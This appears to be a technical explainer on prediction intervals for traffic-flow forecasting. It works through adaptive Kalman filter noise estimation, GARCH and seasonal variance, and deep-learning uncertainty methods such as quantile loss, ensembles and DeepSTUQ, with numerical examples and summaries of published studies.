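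Q and R are hard to estimate separately because a single number, Ĉ, cannot determine both. In the local-level model, Q = 3,674 and R = 2,249 produce the same innovation variance as Q = 900 and R = 4,900, and therefore the same one-step interval of ±170. Checking only one-step coverage therefore cannot show which pair is right, even though four steps ahead the first gives an interval of ±267 and the second ±198.

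The order of the innovations contains the missing information. With the right gain, successive innovations are uncorrelated. If the true variances are 900 and 4,900 but the filter uses the other pair, its gain is 0.7 instead of 0.346, and it overreacts to each observation. Successive innovations then have a correlation of −0.27, although their standard deviation rises by only 7%. A correlation estimated from 20 values has a standard error of about 0.22, so a short window can't reliably detect this one. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* describes identifying noise covariances as a fifty-year-old problem with few reliable algorithms and continuing dispute about when a solution exists.

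Suppose the filter has a memory of 20 when the crash cuts the flow by 600. The squared innovation of 360,000 raises Ĉ from about 7,500 to 25,125. Applying both formulas gives R̂ = 22,527 and Q̂ = 3,016, and the next interval widens to ±323. But the gain falls from 0.35 to 0.17 because most of the extra variance went into R, as if the detector had become less reliable. The forecasts therefore adjust to the new flow half as fast, when they should be adjusting quickly. If R stays at 4,900 and only Q changes, the gain rises to 0.49, but the interval widens to only ±192.

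Fixing the measurement noise variance, R, makes sense for traffic because Poisson arrivals give a reasonable value for it. *A geometric perspective of state estimation using Kalman filters* (2025) notes that engineers can often determine measurement noise reliably beforehand, while process noise is harder to determine. Leon Ojeda and colleagues also held R constant in one of their two models, so that the first forecasts would follow the trend of the current flow.

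Their formula for R̂, like the one above, contains a subtraction, so a quiet spell can make the result negative. They chose a window of four one-minute observations because it gave the smallest percentage error. With that window, the local-level example would produce a negative R̂ about 20% of the time, although the true value is 4,900. With a window of 20, this happens less than 1% of the time. When R̂ is negative, programs usually keep the previous value or substitute a small positive one. Either choice raises the average estimate, because it removes values that are too low and leaves those that are too high.

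Leon Ojeda and colleagues tested point accuracy, not intervals, and suggested, as an extension, using the Kalman variance to calculate bounds for travel times. Their variances would need some care because, to forecast up to 45 minutes ahead, the filter treats a historical average or another method's forecast as an observation. Its innovations are then differences between two forecasts, and give little information about how far the real flow will be from either.

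Another widely used method, by Sage and Husa, replaces the window with a running update in which old innovations gradually lose weight. *The Application of Adaptive Kalman Filter in Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2013) used this method to counter divergence. A filter diverges when its variance is too small, so it gives new observations too little weight and drifts from the data. Simulations showed better tracking and more precise forecasts.

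Pezzella, Cimorelli and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin*, found that the Sage–Husa update can also push Q steadily upwards, by counting uncertainty carried over from earlier states as new process noise. A simple version of the mistake is to add P⁺ to the estimate of Q. In the local-level example, this would turn a correct Q of 900 into 900 + 1,698 = 2,598, and the larger Q would raise the next P⁺. Their correction removes the carried-over part. Q then stops changing, on average, when the mean of e²/S is 1, meaning that the innovations are as large as the filter predicts.

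### How long should the memory be?

A longer memory makes the variance estimate less erratic but more outdated. If the innovation e is normal with mean zero and variance S, then e² has a mean of S and a standard deviation of S√2. Averaging m independent values of e² divides that standard deviation by √m, so the relative error of the variance estimate is about √(2/m).

| Memory size m | Time covered with 15-minute data | Relative error of the variance | Coverage of "95%" intervals in steady traffic |
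|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 5 hours | 32% | 94% |
| 100 | 25 hours | 14% | 95% |

Coverage falls because the interval is sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide, and the narrow intervals add more misses than the wide ones prevent. In steady traffic, a memory of m = 20 lowers coverage only slightly. Heavy-tailed errors make the variance estimate less accurate, though. If the errors have a kurtosis of 6, against 3 for a normal distribution, the estimate's relative error is √(5/m), or 50% at m = 20 and 22% at m = 100.

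If traffic becomes volatile and the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the old interval covers only 67% of the flows. After ten 15-minute observations, or two and a half hours, a memory of 20 has typically brought coverage back to about 88%, but a memory of 100 has reached only 74%. By then the rush hour is probably over. A memory of 100 spans more than a day, so it averages night and peak traffic together and can't follow the daily cycle at all.

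The following table uses the earlier example of a crash that cuts the flow from 1,200 to 600 vehicles per hour. All methods use the same point forecasts and differ only in the variance, which comes from either GARCH with the earlier coefficients or the average Ĉ. The variance starts at about 7,500 in every case.

| Forecast after the drop | Error | Fixed variance | GARCH | Memory of 20 | Memory of 100 |
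|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | ±170 | ±170 | ±170 | ±170 |
| Second | 392 | ±170 | ±547 | ±311 | ±206 |
| Third | 256 | ±170 | ±575 | ±353 | ±219 |
| Fourth | 168 | ±170 | ±534 | ±368 | ±224 |

The interval misses three times with the fixed variance or a memory of 100, twice with a memory of 20, and once with GARCH. Every method misses the first time because it computes the variance from past errors, which were ordinary. One such crash a day would add only about one percentage point to the kickoff percentage (one quarter-hour in 96), even though the interval would miss the onset of every crash.

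GARCH reacts faster here because it puts a weight of 0.2 on the latest squared error, while a memory of 20 errors gives it 0.05. Even if traffic is perfectly calm after the drop, the GARCH interval takes nearly three hours to return to about ±170. With a memory of 20, the crash stays in the average for five hours and then leaves it all at once, so the interval narrows abruptly even though nothing has happened on the road.

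### The 2014 test

In 2003, Williams and Hoel noted that their seasonal model could run inside an adaptive Kalman filter and called for research to test the idea. Guo and colleagues tested it with the SARIMA and GARCH structure, comparing adaptive filters with conventional ones on real traffic data. In their abstract, they describe the adaptive approach's forecasts and intervals as "workable." The approach adapted better than conventional filters when traffic was highly volatile, and its performance stabilized as the memory size increased.

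The abstract doesn't name the estimator. A memory size is consistent with a limited-memory method like Myers and Tapley's, but other estimators also have one, so it doesn't justify attributing the results to a particular formula. The word "workable" doesn't specify a kickoff percentage either.

The finding on memory size roughly matches the relative error given by √(2/m). Increasing the memory from 20 to 40 innovations reduces this error from 32% to 22%, while increasing it from 100 to 120 reduces it only from 14% to 13%. An adaptive filter with a very long memory is nearly a conventional filter, so stable performance at large m doesn't by itself show that adaptation helps. The adaptive filter's better performance in volatile traffic is more relevant evidence of that benefit.

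In a study of river flow, Pezzella and colleagues ran their corrected adaptive filter on 37 years of daily inflows to a reservoir basin in southern Italy. They examined the intervals by season and flow level as well as over the whole record, and warn that overall measures may hide inconsistencies at high flows. Average coverage could hide the same problem on a road. If the road's intervals contained 97% of the flows in nine quarter-hours out of ten but only 77% in the busiest tenth, overall coverage would still be 95%.

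### Outliers

Squaring the errors makes every adaptive variance sensitive to a single bad reading. If a detector fails and reports zero when the forecast is 1,200, the GARCH example gives

h = 750 + 0.2 × 1,200² + 0.7 × 7,500 = 294,000.

The next interval is ±1,063, which is too wide to be useful for signal timing. If later errors are ordinary, the variance takes more than eight hours to fall to twice its long-run value.

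In a dissertation, Guo found that outliers significantly affected the forecasting system, and added a component that detects them with a likelihood ratio test. The test compares how probable the data are with and without an unusual event at a given moment. A simpler remedy is to cap each error at three standard deviations before squaring it. In the example, the cap is 260, and the interval after the false zero is only ±274.

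The cap also applies to errors caused by a real crash. The filter treats the error of 600 as 260, so the next interval is again ±274, and the second forecast, off by 392, misses too. A single reading is often not enough to distinguish a detector fault from a real change in traffic. The detector's fault codes or readings from the next station upstream can help.

Removing outliers before estimating the variances has a similar drawback. Williams and Hoel identified incidents that reduce a road's capacity as the main cause of outliers, and modelled them separately so that they wouldn't bias the coefficients. This makes sense for predicting the level of traffic flow, but if the variance also comes from the cleaned data, the intervals leave out the variability that crashes cause.

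### Widening the interval in advance

Much of the change in variance is predictable. Errors are consistently larger on weekday mornings than at night, so a forecaster can adjust its intervals before the day's first large error.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 30 vehicles per hour at night and 160 in the morning peak. During the night, the GARCH example settles at a variance of about 3,100, which gives an interval of ±109 vehicles per hour, nearly twice as wide as it should be. If the errors then jump to their morning level, that interval contains only about half of the flows. GARCH will widen it within an hour or so, but the interval will again be too narrow at the start of the next day's peak.

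Shi, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Seasonal Heteroscedasticity in Vehicular Traffic Condition Series*, proposed four types of seasonal factor for the variance, based on daily or weekly patterns. On highway data from Britain and the United States, these factors gave consistently better intervals than conventional GARCH. They also broke down the kickoff percentage by traffic level, in a figure that the journal reprinted in an *Erratum* (2014). Such a breakdown can reveal intervals that are too wide at night and too narrow at the peak, even when the overall percentage is right.

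The simplest factor is the average squared error at a given time. With the numbers above, the interval would be ±59 at 3:00 and ±314 at 8:00, even before any errors have been observed that day. The choice between daily and weekly patterns again depends on how many past errors there are to average. A separate factor for Tuesday at 8:00 gets one new squared error a week, so after 20 weeks the factor's relative error is still 32%. Pooling the five weekdays gives 100 values and reduces this to 14%, but Friday afternoon then gets the same factor as Tuesday afternoon.

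Seasonal factors computed only once become outdated as travel habits change. In 2018, Huang and colleagues developed an online version that updates them as new data arrive. A simple way to update a factor is to move it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new squared error at that time of the week.

The forecaster can also combine the seasonal and recent parts of the variance by dividing each error by the usual standard deviation for that time of day and applying GARCH to the result. An error of 200 at 8:00 is then 1.25 standard deviations, and the interval hardly changes. The same error at 3:00 is 6.7 standard deviations and makes the interval several times wider. Combining the two parts seems better than using either alone, since the forecaster can anticipate rush hour from the time of day but can detect a crash only from recent errors.

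The expected flow offers a further way to set the variance in advance. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), which concerns random events in general, ties the measurement noise to the filter's latest estimate of the rate:

R = R₀ + c λ̂/T,

where λ̂ is the estimated rate, T is the length of the count and R₀ is a constant. The factor c is 1 for Poisson arrivals and larger for more irregular ones. With R₀ = 0 and c = 1, a 15-minute count at 1,200 vehicles per hour has R = 1,200/0.25 = 4,800, and at 2,400 it has 9,600. The filter knows R before the count arrives, so the usual order of predicting and then updating remains intact. A very high count therefore cannot excuse itself by inflating the variance used to judge it.

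Other recent work adapts the level but keeps the noise variance fixed. *Harnessing Floating Car Data, Traffic Camera Observations, and Network Flow Analysis* (2026) uses an ensemble filter, which represents uncertainty with a collection of possible states instead of a variance formula. The state is a correction factor that brings a neural network's estimates of road volumes into line with camera counts, and it can differ by hour, weekday and traffic regime. The filter works with the factor's logarithm to keep the factor positive. The spread of the ensemble represents uncertainty about the correction, but the camera noise has a single constant variance, so the noise term does not widen the intervals when the counts become more erratic.

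## Why do deep forecasters usually give no reliable interval, and how can they be made to give one?

A Kalman filter has to compute a variance before it can forecast, because its gain depends on one. A neural network can forecast without a variance, and most neural networks for traffic forecasting output a single number for each detector and time. *Adaptive Modeling of Uncertainties for Traffic Forecasting* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) called the neglect of uncertainty in earlier work "a massively missed opportunity". It is easy to add a spread to a network's forecast but harder to make that spread the right size.

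### From detector counts to a forecast

The usual deep forecaster for a whole road network is a spatio-temporal graph neural network. The graph is a set of points with weighted links between them, where each point is a detector. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting*, used a typical network of this kind. It takes the last hour of five-minute counts at every detector and forecasts the next hour in four steps:

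1. The network stores a short list of numbers for each detector and compares these lists to compute a weight for every pair of detectors. The weights for one detector add up to 1. Training sets the stored numbers, so nobody has to supply a road map.
2. It adds to each detector's count the weighted average of the counts elsewhere. If a detector has a weight of 0.7 on the next one upstream and 0.3 on a slip road, and these recorded 90 and 20 vehicles, it adds 69. It then multiplies the result by further trained weights and applies a simple nonlinear function.
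3. It goes through the twelve past counts in order and keeps a hidden state for each detector, which is a list of numbers summarizing the past. Each new state is h(t) = z h(t−1) + (1 − z) c(t), where c comes from the latest counts and the previous state, and z lies between 0 and 1.
4. A final layer turns the last hidden state into twelve forecasts for each detector.

The third step looks like a Kalman update, with 1 − z in place of the gain. The filter derives its gain from P and R, but the network computes z with a formula fitted to past data, so computing z doesn't produce a variance.

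Training starts from random weights. The network forecasts flows that are already known, a loss function measures the error, and the training program changes all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times. The choice of loss function determines what the forecasts mean.

### Squared error gives a mean, absolute error a median

Suppose that after a certain pattern of past flows, the next flow y is equally likely to be 1,100, 1,150, 1,200, 1,250 or 1,800 vehicles per hour. A network can give only one forecast f for this pattern. The average squared error is lowest when its derivative, −2 E(y − f), is zero, so the best f is the mean, 1,300. The average absolute error is lowest when y is equally likely to be above or below f, so the best f is the median, 1,200.

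A network trained to forecast only the mean or median flow gives no measure of the spread around it. If flows are distributed symmetrically between 1,150 and 1,250 in one situation and between 800 and 1,600 in another, a perfectly trained network forecasts 1,200 in both. More data or a larger network doesn't help, since the loss is already as low as it can be.

The simplest remedy is to measure the network's errors after training and give every forecast the same interval. On one Californian dataset, the point forecaster that Qian and colleagues built on had a root mean square error of 32 vehicles per five minutes, so its interval would be about ±63 vehicles at both 3:00 and 8:00. The errors have to come from data that the network didn't train on, because a network with enough weights can partly memorize its training data (overfitting), which makes its errors there too small.

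### Training the network to output a spread

The network can have a second output for the variance. It then trains on the Gaussian likelihood, the probability density that a normal distribution with the forecast mean μ and variance σ² assigns to the observed flow. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term always penalizes a large σ, and the second penalizes a small σ when the error is large. For an error of 200 vehicles per hour, the loss is 6.61 with σ = 100, 5.80 with σ = 200 and 6.12 with σ = 400. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. Both μ and σ depend on the recent counts, so the interval μ ± 1.96σ can be wide in the morning peak and narrow at night.

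Overfitting makes these intervals too narrow. If errors are 10% smaller in training than on new data, σ is 10% too small and 95% intervals contain about 92% of the flows. Where traffic is volatile, the intervals can instead be too wide. The loss changes with μ at a rate of (y − μ)/σ², so an error of a given size has one-sixteenth as much effect at σ = 200 as at σ = 50. Training may then produce poor rush-hour forecasts with a correspondingly large variance. Qian and colleagues added the absolute error to the loss, weighting it 0.9 and the likelihood 0.1, to speed up training and make sure that it converged.

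Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For an upper bound U that 97.5% of flows should stay below, it is

0.975 (y − U) if y is above U, and 0.025 (U − y) if y is below.

As with the interval score, the average loss is lowest when 2.5% of flows exceed the upper bound. The lower bound uses the same loss with the factors exchanged. The sum of the two losses, multiplied by 2/α, is exactly the interval score. For the interval from 999 to 1,401 and a flow of 1,300, the loss is 7.525 for the lower bound and 2.525 for the upper, and 40 × 10.05 = 402, which is again the width. Training a network on both losses therefore minimizes the score a forecaster would use to judge its intervals.

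The bounds are hard to learn because few observations lie near them. One of the datasets that Qian and colleagues used covers 62 days, with 37 for training. A given five-minute weekday slot occurs about 26 times in those 37 days, and fewer than one of those counts should exceed the upper bound. The network therefore also has to learn from other times and detectors, and if it fits the few extreme counts too closely, the bounds end up too near the middle. If the two bounds are computed separately, they can even cross.

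Wu and colleagues' method, QuanTraffic, adds a quantile layer to an existing network and trains it with this loss. It then widens or narrows the intervals using errors on held-out data, with a separate adjustment for each detector and horizon. They tested it with five networks on seven public speed and flow datasets and report consistently better results than five other uncertainty methods. The adjustment doesn't depend on the time of day, so any difference between night and rush-hour intervals has to come from the quantile layer.

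A third option is to train the lower and upper bounds directly on the two quantities that papers report, by minimizing the average width with a penalty if coverage falls below 95%. Coverage is a count, which doesn't respond to small changes in a bound, so training has to replace it with a smooth approximation. A more serious problem is that both quantities are averages. Suppose that half the flows are night flows, with errors of standard deviation 30, and half are peak flows, with 160. Intervals that cover 95% of each group are ±59 and ±314, with an average width of 372. But intervals of ±75 and ±273 also cover 95% overall, and their average width is only 348. They contain 99% of the night flows and 91% of the peak flows. The loss is lower for these intervals, so a well-trained network would produce them. Quantile loss doesn't have this flaw, because widening the bounds at night doesn't reduce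 the loss from a miss at the peak.

### Running several networks

All the methods so far use one set of weights as if it were correct. Dropout can be used to show how much the forecast depends on those weights. During training, it switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when forecasting, so each run uses different units and gives a slightly different forecast. The spread over perhaps ten runs represents uncertainty about the weights.

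A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the training data and to differ for rare ones. Every network must be trained and run, so an ensemble takes more computation than a single network. In *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states*, Li, Knoop and van Lint (2024) chose ensembles over Monte Carlo dropout, citing evidence that dropout works less well in deeper networks and when new data differ from the training data.

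If each of the K networks (or each dropout run) outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the total variance is

Var(y) ≈ average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

If we pick a network at random and then draw a flow from the distribution it predicts, the flow varies because of both the draw and the choice of network. Variation from the draw is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and variation from the choice of network is the epistemic part.

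Suppose five networks forecast flows of 1,180, 1,190, 1,200, 1,210 and 1,220, each with a standard deviation of 80. The average variance is 6,400 and the variance of the means is 200, so the total variance is 6,600 and the 95% interval is ±159. Using only the disagreement between the networks would be like mistaking a confidence interval for a prediction interval. It would give ±28, which would contain about 27% of the flows.

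Both sources of disagreement also have their own weaknesses. The spread from dropout depends on a rate the engineer chooses. For a layer with fixed weights, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the variance that dropout adds by 2.25, even if the road conditions are the same. The networks in an ensemble have the same design and are trained on the same data, so they can share an error. If none of them receives the football fixture list, they will all fail to anticipate the traffic from a match.

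### DeepSTUQ, step by step

Qian and colleagues combined most of these ideas in DeepSTUQ, a method with three training stages. The first stage trains the graph network with dropout for 100 passes through the training data, using one output layer for the mean and another for the variance.

The second stage imitates an ensemble without storing several networks. Over 20 more passes through the data, the training program alternates between steps that start large, which move the weights away from their current values, and small steps, which let them settle. After each settling phase, it adds the current weights to a running average, so the final network's weights are the average of ten sets.

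The third stage multiplies all the predicted variances by a single factor, chosen to maximize the likelihood of held-out data. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this factor is the average of e²/σ² over the held-out errors. If the squared errors are 10% larger than predicted, every variance increases by 10%. After scaling, the ratio of squared error to variance averages 1 on the held-out data, as e²/S does when the corrected adaptive filter of Pezzella and colleagues is in balance. To forecast, DeepSTUQ runs the final network ten times with dropout and adds the two parts of the variance.

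The data came from four sets of California freeway detectors, each with 170 to 883 detectors and 59 to 98 days of five-minute flows. A fifth of each set, 12 to 20 days, was for testing. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, with their average width in vehicles per five minutes in brackets.

| Method | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout spread only | 43.9% (20) | 34.2% (17) | 53.7% (31) | 49.9% (24) |
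| Ensemble spread only | 31.2% (13) | 42.6% (22) | 38.1% (19) | 50.2% (24) |
| Quantile loss | 89.5% (66) | 91.9% (92) | 91.8% (97) | 94.0% (82) |
| Mean and variance | 92.1% (74) | 93.1% (103) | 93.9% (113) | 94.8% (93) |
| Mean, variance and dropout | 93.6% (73) | 95.2% (108) | 95.8% (112) | 95.9% (91) |
| DeepSTUQ | 94.8% (77) | 95.2% (105) | 95.7% (112) | 95.7% (90) |

(The ensemble here is a cheap version that saves ten networks from one training run.)

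The methods in the first two rows leave out the randomness of traffic, so their intervals are too narrow. On PEMS04, the average dropout interval is about ±9 vehicles, which would cover Poisson variation only on a road with fewer than about 20 vehicles in five minutes.

Adding dropout to the mean and variance outputs raised coverage on every dataset, even though the intervals became slightly narrower on three of the four. The point forecasts improved by 3 to 5% on those three, so the intervals were better placed. Judging by the widths, the variance from dropout is only about 3 to 8% of the total.

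DeepSTUQ's remaining advantage over that simpler combination is small. It raised coverage on PEMS03 from 93.6% to 94.8%, and on the other three datasets it had nearly the same coverage with intervals up to 3% narrower. The third stage worked as intended. It widened the intervals by 2 to 3% where they had covered too few flows or barely enough, and narrowed them by 5% on PEMS08, where they had covered 96.3%.

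These results are good when averaged over all detectors, hours and horizons up to an hour. Qian and colleagues go too far in also concluding from them that the assumption of a normal distribution is credible, because very different distributions can give 95% coverage at this one nominal level.

### Randomness in traffic or ignorance of the model?

*Quantifying uncertainty in deep spatiotemporal forecasting* (D. Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) had already compared Bayesian methods, which treat a network's weights as uncertain, with frequentist ones, which use fixed weights and add a spread by other means. According to Qian and colleagues, the Bayesian methods gave more robust point forecasts and the frequentist ones better coverage. The results for California fit this pattern, but whether a method is Bayesian or frequentist matters less than whether it includes the aleatoric part. Adding a variance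 output to dropout raised coverage from 34 to 54% of the flows to 94 to 96%.

In the Delft study, Li and colleagues directly examined which part of the uncertainty is larger. They trained up to 15 graph networks on speed and flow data from 2018 for 193 stretches of highway around Amsterdam, each 400 metres long. The networks forecast speed up to 40 minutes ahead, only during and around congestion. They were tested on data from spring 2019 and from spring 2022, after the lockdowns. Each network output a Beta distribution, which, unlike a normal distribution, stays between zero and the speed limit.

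Aleatoric uncertainty was much larger than epistemic uncertainty at every horizon and in both years. Li and colleagues concluded that neither more speed and flow data nor more sophisticated models would improve forecasts much, but that other kinds of data, such as the paths of individual vehicles, might. They added that this depends on their model design. This matters because an ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree, so a flaw shared by every network enters their predicted variances and looks like randomness in the traffic.

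The variance of the networks' means was also a poor indicator of changed traffic. By that measure, epistemic uncertainty was about the same in 2022 as in 2019. A second measure, which compares the networks' whole distributions instead of only their means, was clearly higher in 2022. The variance of the means tends to rise and fall with the total variance, and traffic in 2022 was less congested and so less variable.

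Li and colleagues then trained another network to output a probability for each 1 km/h speed interval, without assuming the distribution's shape. A few minutes ahead, it predicted one peak near the actual speed. Further ahead, the distribution often split into two peaks, one for free-flowing traffic and one for congestion. Near a bottleneck, whether traffic breaks down may depend on one driver braking hard or changing lanes aggressively, which averaged detector data doesn't show. A distribution with only one peak would have its mean between the two, at 50 to 60 km/h, a speed at which traffic seldom stays.

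They chose speed because a low flow can mean either an empty road or a jam. Flow won't separate into two groups as speed does at every breakdown, since a congested road may still carry nearly as many vehicles, but it would if a lane were blocked. Suppose a road usually carries 1,800 vehicles per hour with a standard deviation of 50, but there is a 5% chance of a crash that cuts this to 1,000. The mean is 1,760 and the standard deviation 181, so a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives a 95% interval from 1,404 to 2,116. This interval has the stated 95% coverage because it contains practically every flow without a crash, but it misses every flow after a crash, which a traffic manager would most want to know about. A 50% interval from the same distribution would contain about 90% of the flows, so checking a second nominal level would reveal that the distribution has the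 wrong shape.

A network can represent a future with several likely outcomes by outputting several normal distributions, each with a probability. An accurate forecast may then be two ranges, one around 1,800 and one around 1,000, instead of a single wide interval containing many flows that rarely occur.

### Sampling possible futures

Generative models go further and produce whole examples of what might happen. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until what remains looks like an hour of traffic. Each new random start gives another possible hour. With enough of these samples, the forecaster can estimate the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at any time in the hour, even when the distribution has two peaks.

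The samples also preserve the correlation between successive flows, which separate intervals omit. Someone planning a lane closure needs this correlation to work out the uncertainty in the average flow over an hour. If each of four quarter-hourly flows has a standard deviation of 80 vehicles per hour, the hourly average has a standard deviation of 40 when the errors are independent and 80 when they are perfectly correlated.

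Even if a model is perfect, the range from the lowest to the highest of n samples contains the real flow with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). This is 82% for ten samples, and reaching 95% takes 39. The more common failure is that the model's samples are too similar, which makes the intervals too narrow.

DeepNPTS is a neural network that forecasts by sampling from past values and learns which ones to favour. Manokhin (2026), in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, found that its 95% intervals covered only 66% of observations on average across six datasets (electricity, exchange rates, solar energy, taxi, traffic and Wikipedia). Coverage was below 95% on all six, including traffic, where the data are hourly road occupancy rates, not flows.

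The misses also came in clusters. In half of the 380 forecast windows, coverage was 82% or more, but in the worst tenth the intervals contained at most about one of the 24 or 30 values, so a planner relying on one of those forecasts would be wrong nearly all day.

The 66% coverage is not fair evidence against deep learning in general. DeepNPTS was designed to learn from many related series together, but Manokhin retrained it from scratch on each one, without tuning, and he limits his claim to this configuration. A simpler method in the test, which samples past values from the same season and past forecast errors without any training, covered 89% and took 16 seconds for the whole test, compared with two and a half hours for DeepNPTS. Another simple method, which draws past values and favours recent ones, covered exactly 95% but came last of six on a score that combines calibration and sharpness.

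### Roads without a detector

Epistemic uncertainty matters more where the network has no history to learn from. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* tests this on 2,371 Madrid road segments with detectors, using 15-minute flows from August 2024. The networks received counts from 40% of these segments and data from vehicles that report their position. The counts on the other 60% served only to check the results.

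The model proposed there, TA-ANP, outputs a mean and a variance. It runs 30 times, each time applying dropout and drawing a random set of numbers that represents one traffic pattern consistent with the counts. The table compares it with an adapted version of DeepSTUQ and with UIGNN, another graph network that outputs uncertainty. The intervals have a nominal level of 95%, and their average widths are in brackets.

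| Model | Forecast, detector visible | Current flow, detector hidden | Forecast, detector hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA-ANP | 96% (83) | 93% (121) | 92% (123) |
| DeepSTUQ, adapted | 89% (81) | 86% (122) | 81% (117) |
| UIGNN | 94% (94) | 87% (137) | 91% (162) |

DeepSTUQ's coverage was 89% at visible detectors, well below the 95 to 96% it reached in California. Here it had to do three tasks at once, which its designers never intended, and authors may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. But the comparison still suggests that good coverage on one set of roads doesn't automatically carry over to another.

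Narrow intervals aren't the only cause of misses. UIGNN's intervals for the current flow at hidden detectors were 13% wider than TA-ANP's but missed almost twice as many flows. DistPred, a method that adds a distribution to an existing forecaster, produced intervals about as wide as TA-ANP's at visible detectors, but they covered only 10% of the flows. Its point forecasts were good, and intervals of that width centred on them would have contained most flows, so the intervals must have been in the wrong place. This looks like a fault in the adaptation, and counting the misses was enough to reveal it.

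In a separate run without dropout, TA-ANP's coverage of current flows at hidden detectors fell from 94% to 78%, while coverage at visible ones stayed about the same. Part of the fall came from worse forecasts, since dropout also reduces overfitting. With dropout during training but not when forecasting, coverage was 90%. The Delft finding that randomness in traffic dominates therefore seems to hold for roads with plenty of their own data, but not for roads where the network must estimate flow from the surroundings. All the Madrid data come from a single holiday month, so coverage after schools reopen is untested.

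### Rare events make most intervals too wide

Overfitting, missing variance terms and changed traffic all make intervals too narrow. Even with plenty of data, a network can also make its intervals too wide for ordinary traffic. Suppose 1% of flows follow an incident that the network can't recognize from its inputs, and the errors are then ten times as large as usual. With the usual variance set to 1, the overall variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the network's standard deviation is 41% too large for ordinary traffic. Its 95% intervals contain 99.4% of the ordinary flows and 22% of those after an incident.

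Adding an input that separates ordinary days from the aftermath of incidents, such as incident reports or roadworks schedules, would be better than narrowing all the intervals. An engineer might reasonably narrow them because overall coverage is 98.7%, but this would make them even worse after incidents, although more useful on ordinary days.

Quantile loss, by contrast, places each bound according to how many flows lie beyond it, not how far beyond, so a few extreme errors hardly move the bound. On the same data, its intervals would be only slightly wider than ordinary traffic needs and would miss nearly all the flows after incidents.

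### A proof that coverage approaches the nominal level

*CAST-CKT* (Fofanah, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical argument that a network's intervals will become calibrated. CAST-CKT is a graph network for cities with little traffic data. It learns from other cities and adapts to the new one using measures of how chaotic the traffic is, and so how hard it is to predict. The network has three output layers, for short, medium and long horizons. Each gives a mean and a variance, and the network blends them with weights that add up to 1.

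The proof has three steps. On average, the Gaussian likelihood is highest when the predicted mean and variance equal the true ones. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so with unlimited data its outputs approach the true mean and variance. Finally, if the errors in the mean and variance shrink to zero, the coverage of μ ± 1.96σ approaches 95%.

The last step still works well with moderate errors, which lower coverage by only a few percentage points, provided the flows are normally distributed. For example, if the mean is off by half a standard deviation, coverage is still 92%.

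The theorem assumes that. In the crash example, the correct mean and variance happened to give 95% coverage because the chance of a crash was 5%. If the chance is 10%, the correct mean and variance give an interval from 1,240 to 2,200, which has 90% coverage. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the network has already found the correct mean and variance.

The other assumptions are just as unrealistic. The proof assumes unlimited data from the same traffic that the network will forecast, and it assumes that training finds the best weights. CAST-CKT is meant for a new city with little data. In the experiments, that city supplied three days of data, so each detector had recorded the traffic at 8:00 three times.

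The blending formula also averages the three layers' variances without accounting for the disagreement between their means. If the layers forecast 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 with equal weights and a standard deviation of 80 each, the formula gives a standard deviation of 80. Adding the variance of the means, as in a deep ensemble, gives 114. The omission is harmless in the theorem's limit, where all three layers converge on the same answer, but not with three days of data.

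The main experiments report point accuracy, and CAST-CKT was more accurate than the other methods in nearly every comparison. In a case study of Chengdu, the average error was 2.3 times as large in chaotic traffic as in regular traffic (4.82 against 2.10), but Fofanah and colleagues report that the intervals widened by only 45 to 60% when traffic turned chaotic. If that increase is relative to regular traffic, and assuming normal errors, intervals that covered 95% of the observations in regular traffic would cover only about 78 to 83% in chaotic traffic. Counting the observations that fall outside the intervals, separately for each kind of traffic, would show whether coverage drops this way.

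## Can a neural network be built into a Kalman filter without losing the variance?

Whether the filter keeps its variance depends on which part of it the network replaces. If the network supplies F, Q and R, the filter still computes its variance in the usual way. If the network supplies the Kalman gain, the filter can update its estimate without a variance, so it doesn't compute one. If the network is the model of how traffic changes, the filter has to carry its variance through a nonlinear function, which the standard equations can't do exactly.

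### A network that supplies the noise variances

Deep state-space models keep the whole Kalman filter. A recurrent network reads inputs such as the time of day and outputs the filter's parameters for each interval. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, writes the model in essentially this form:

y(t) = a(t)ᵀ l(t) + φ(t) ε(t)

l(t) = F(t) l(t−1) + q(t) + Σ(t) η(t)

Here l is the state, a takes the place of H, q is a predictable shift, and ε and η are standard normal noise, so the squares of φ and Σ are R and Q. *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024) points out that, given the network's outputs, this is an ordinary linear Gaussian model whose parameters change over time. The Kalman equations therefore still apply.

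In the local-level example, suppose that at 8:00 the network raises Q from 900 to 8,000 and R from 4,900 to 9,600. The forecast variance becomes 1,698 + 8,000 + 9,600 = 19,298, which widens the interval from ±170 to ±272 vehicles per hour. The gain rises from 0.35 to 0.50.

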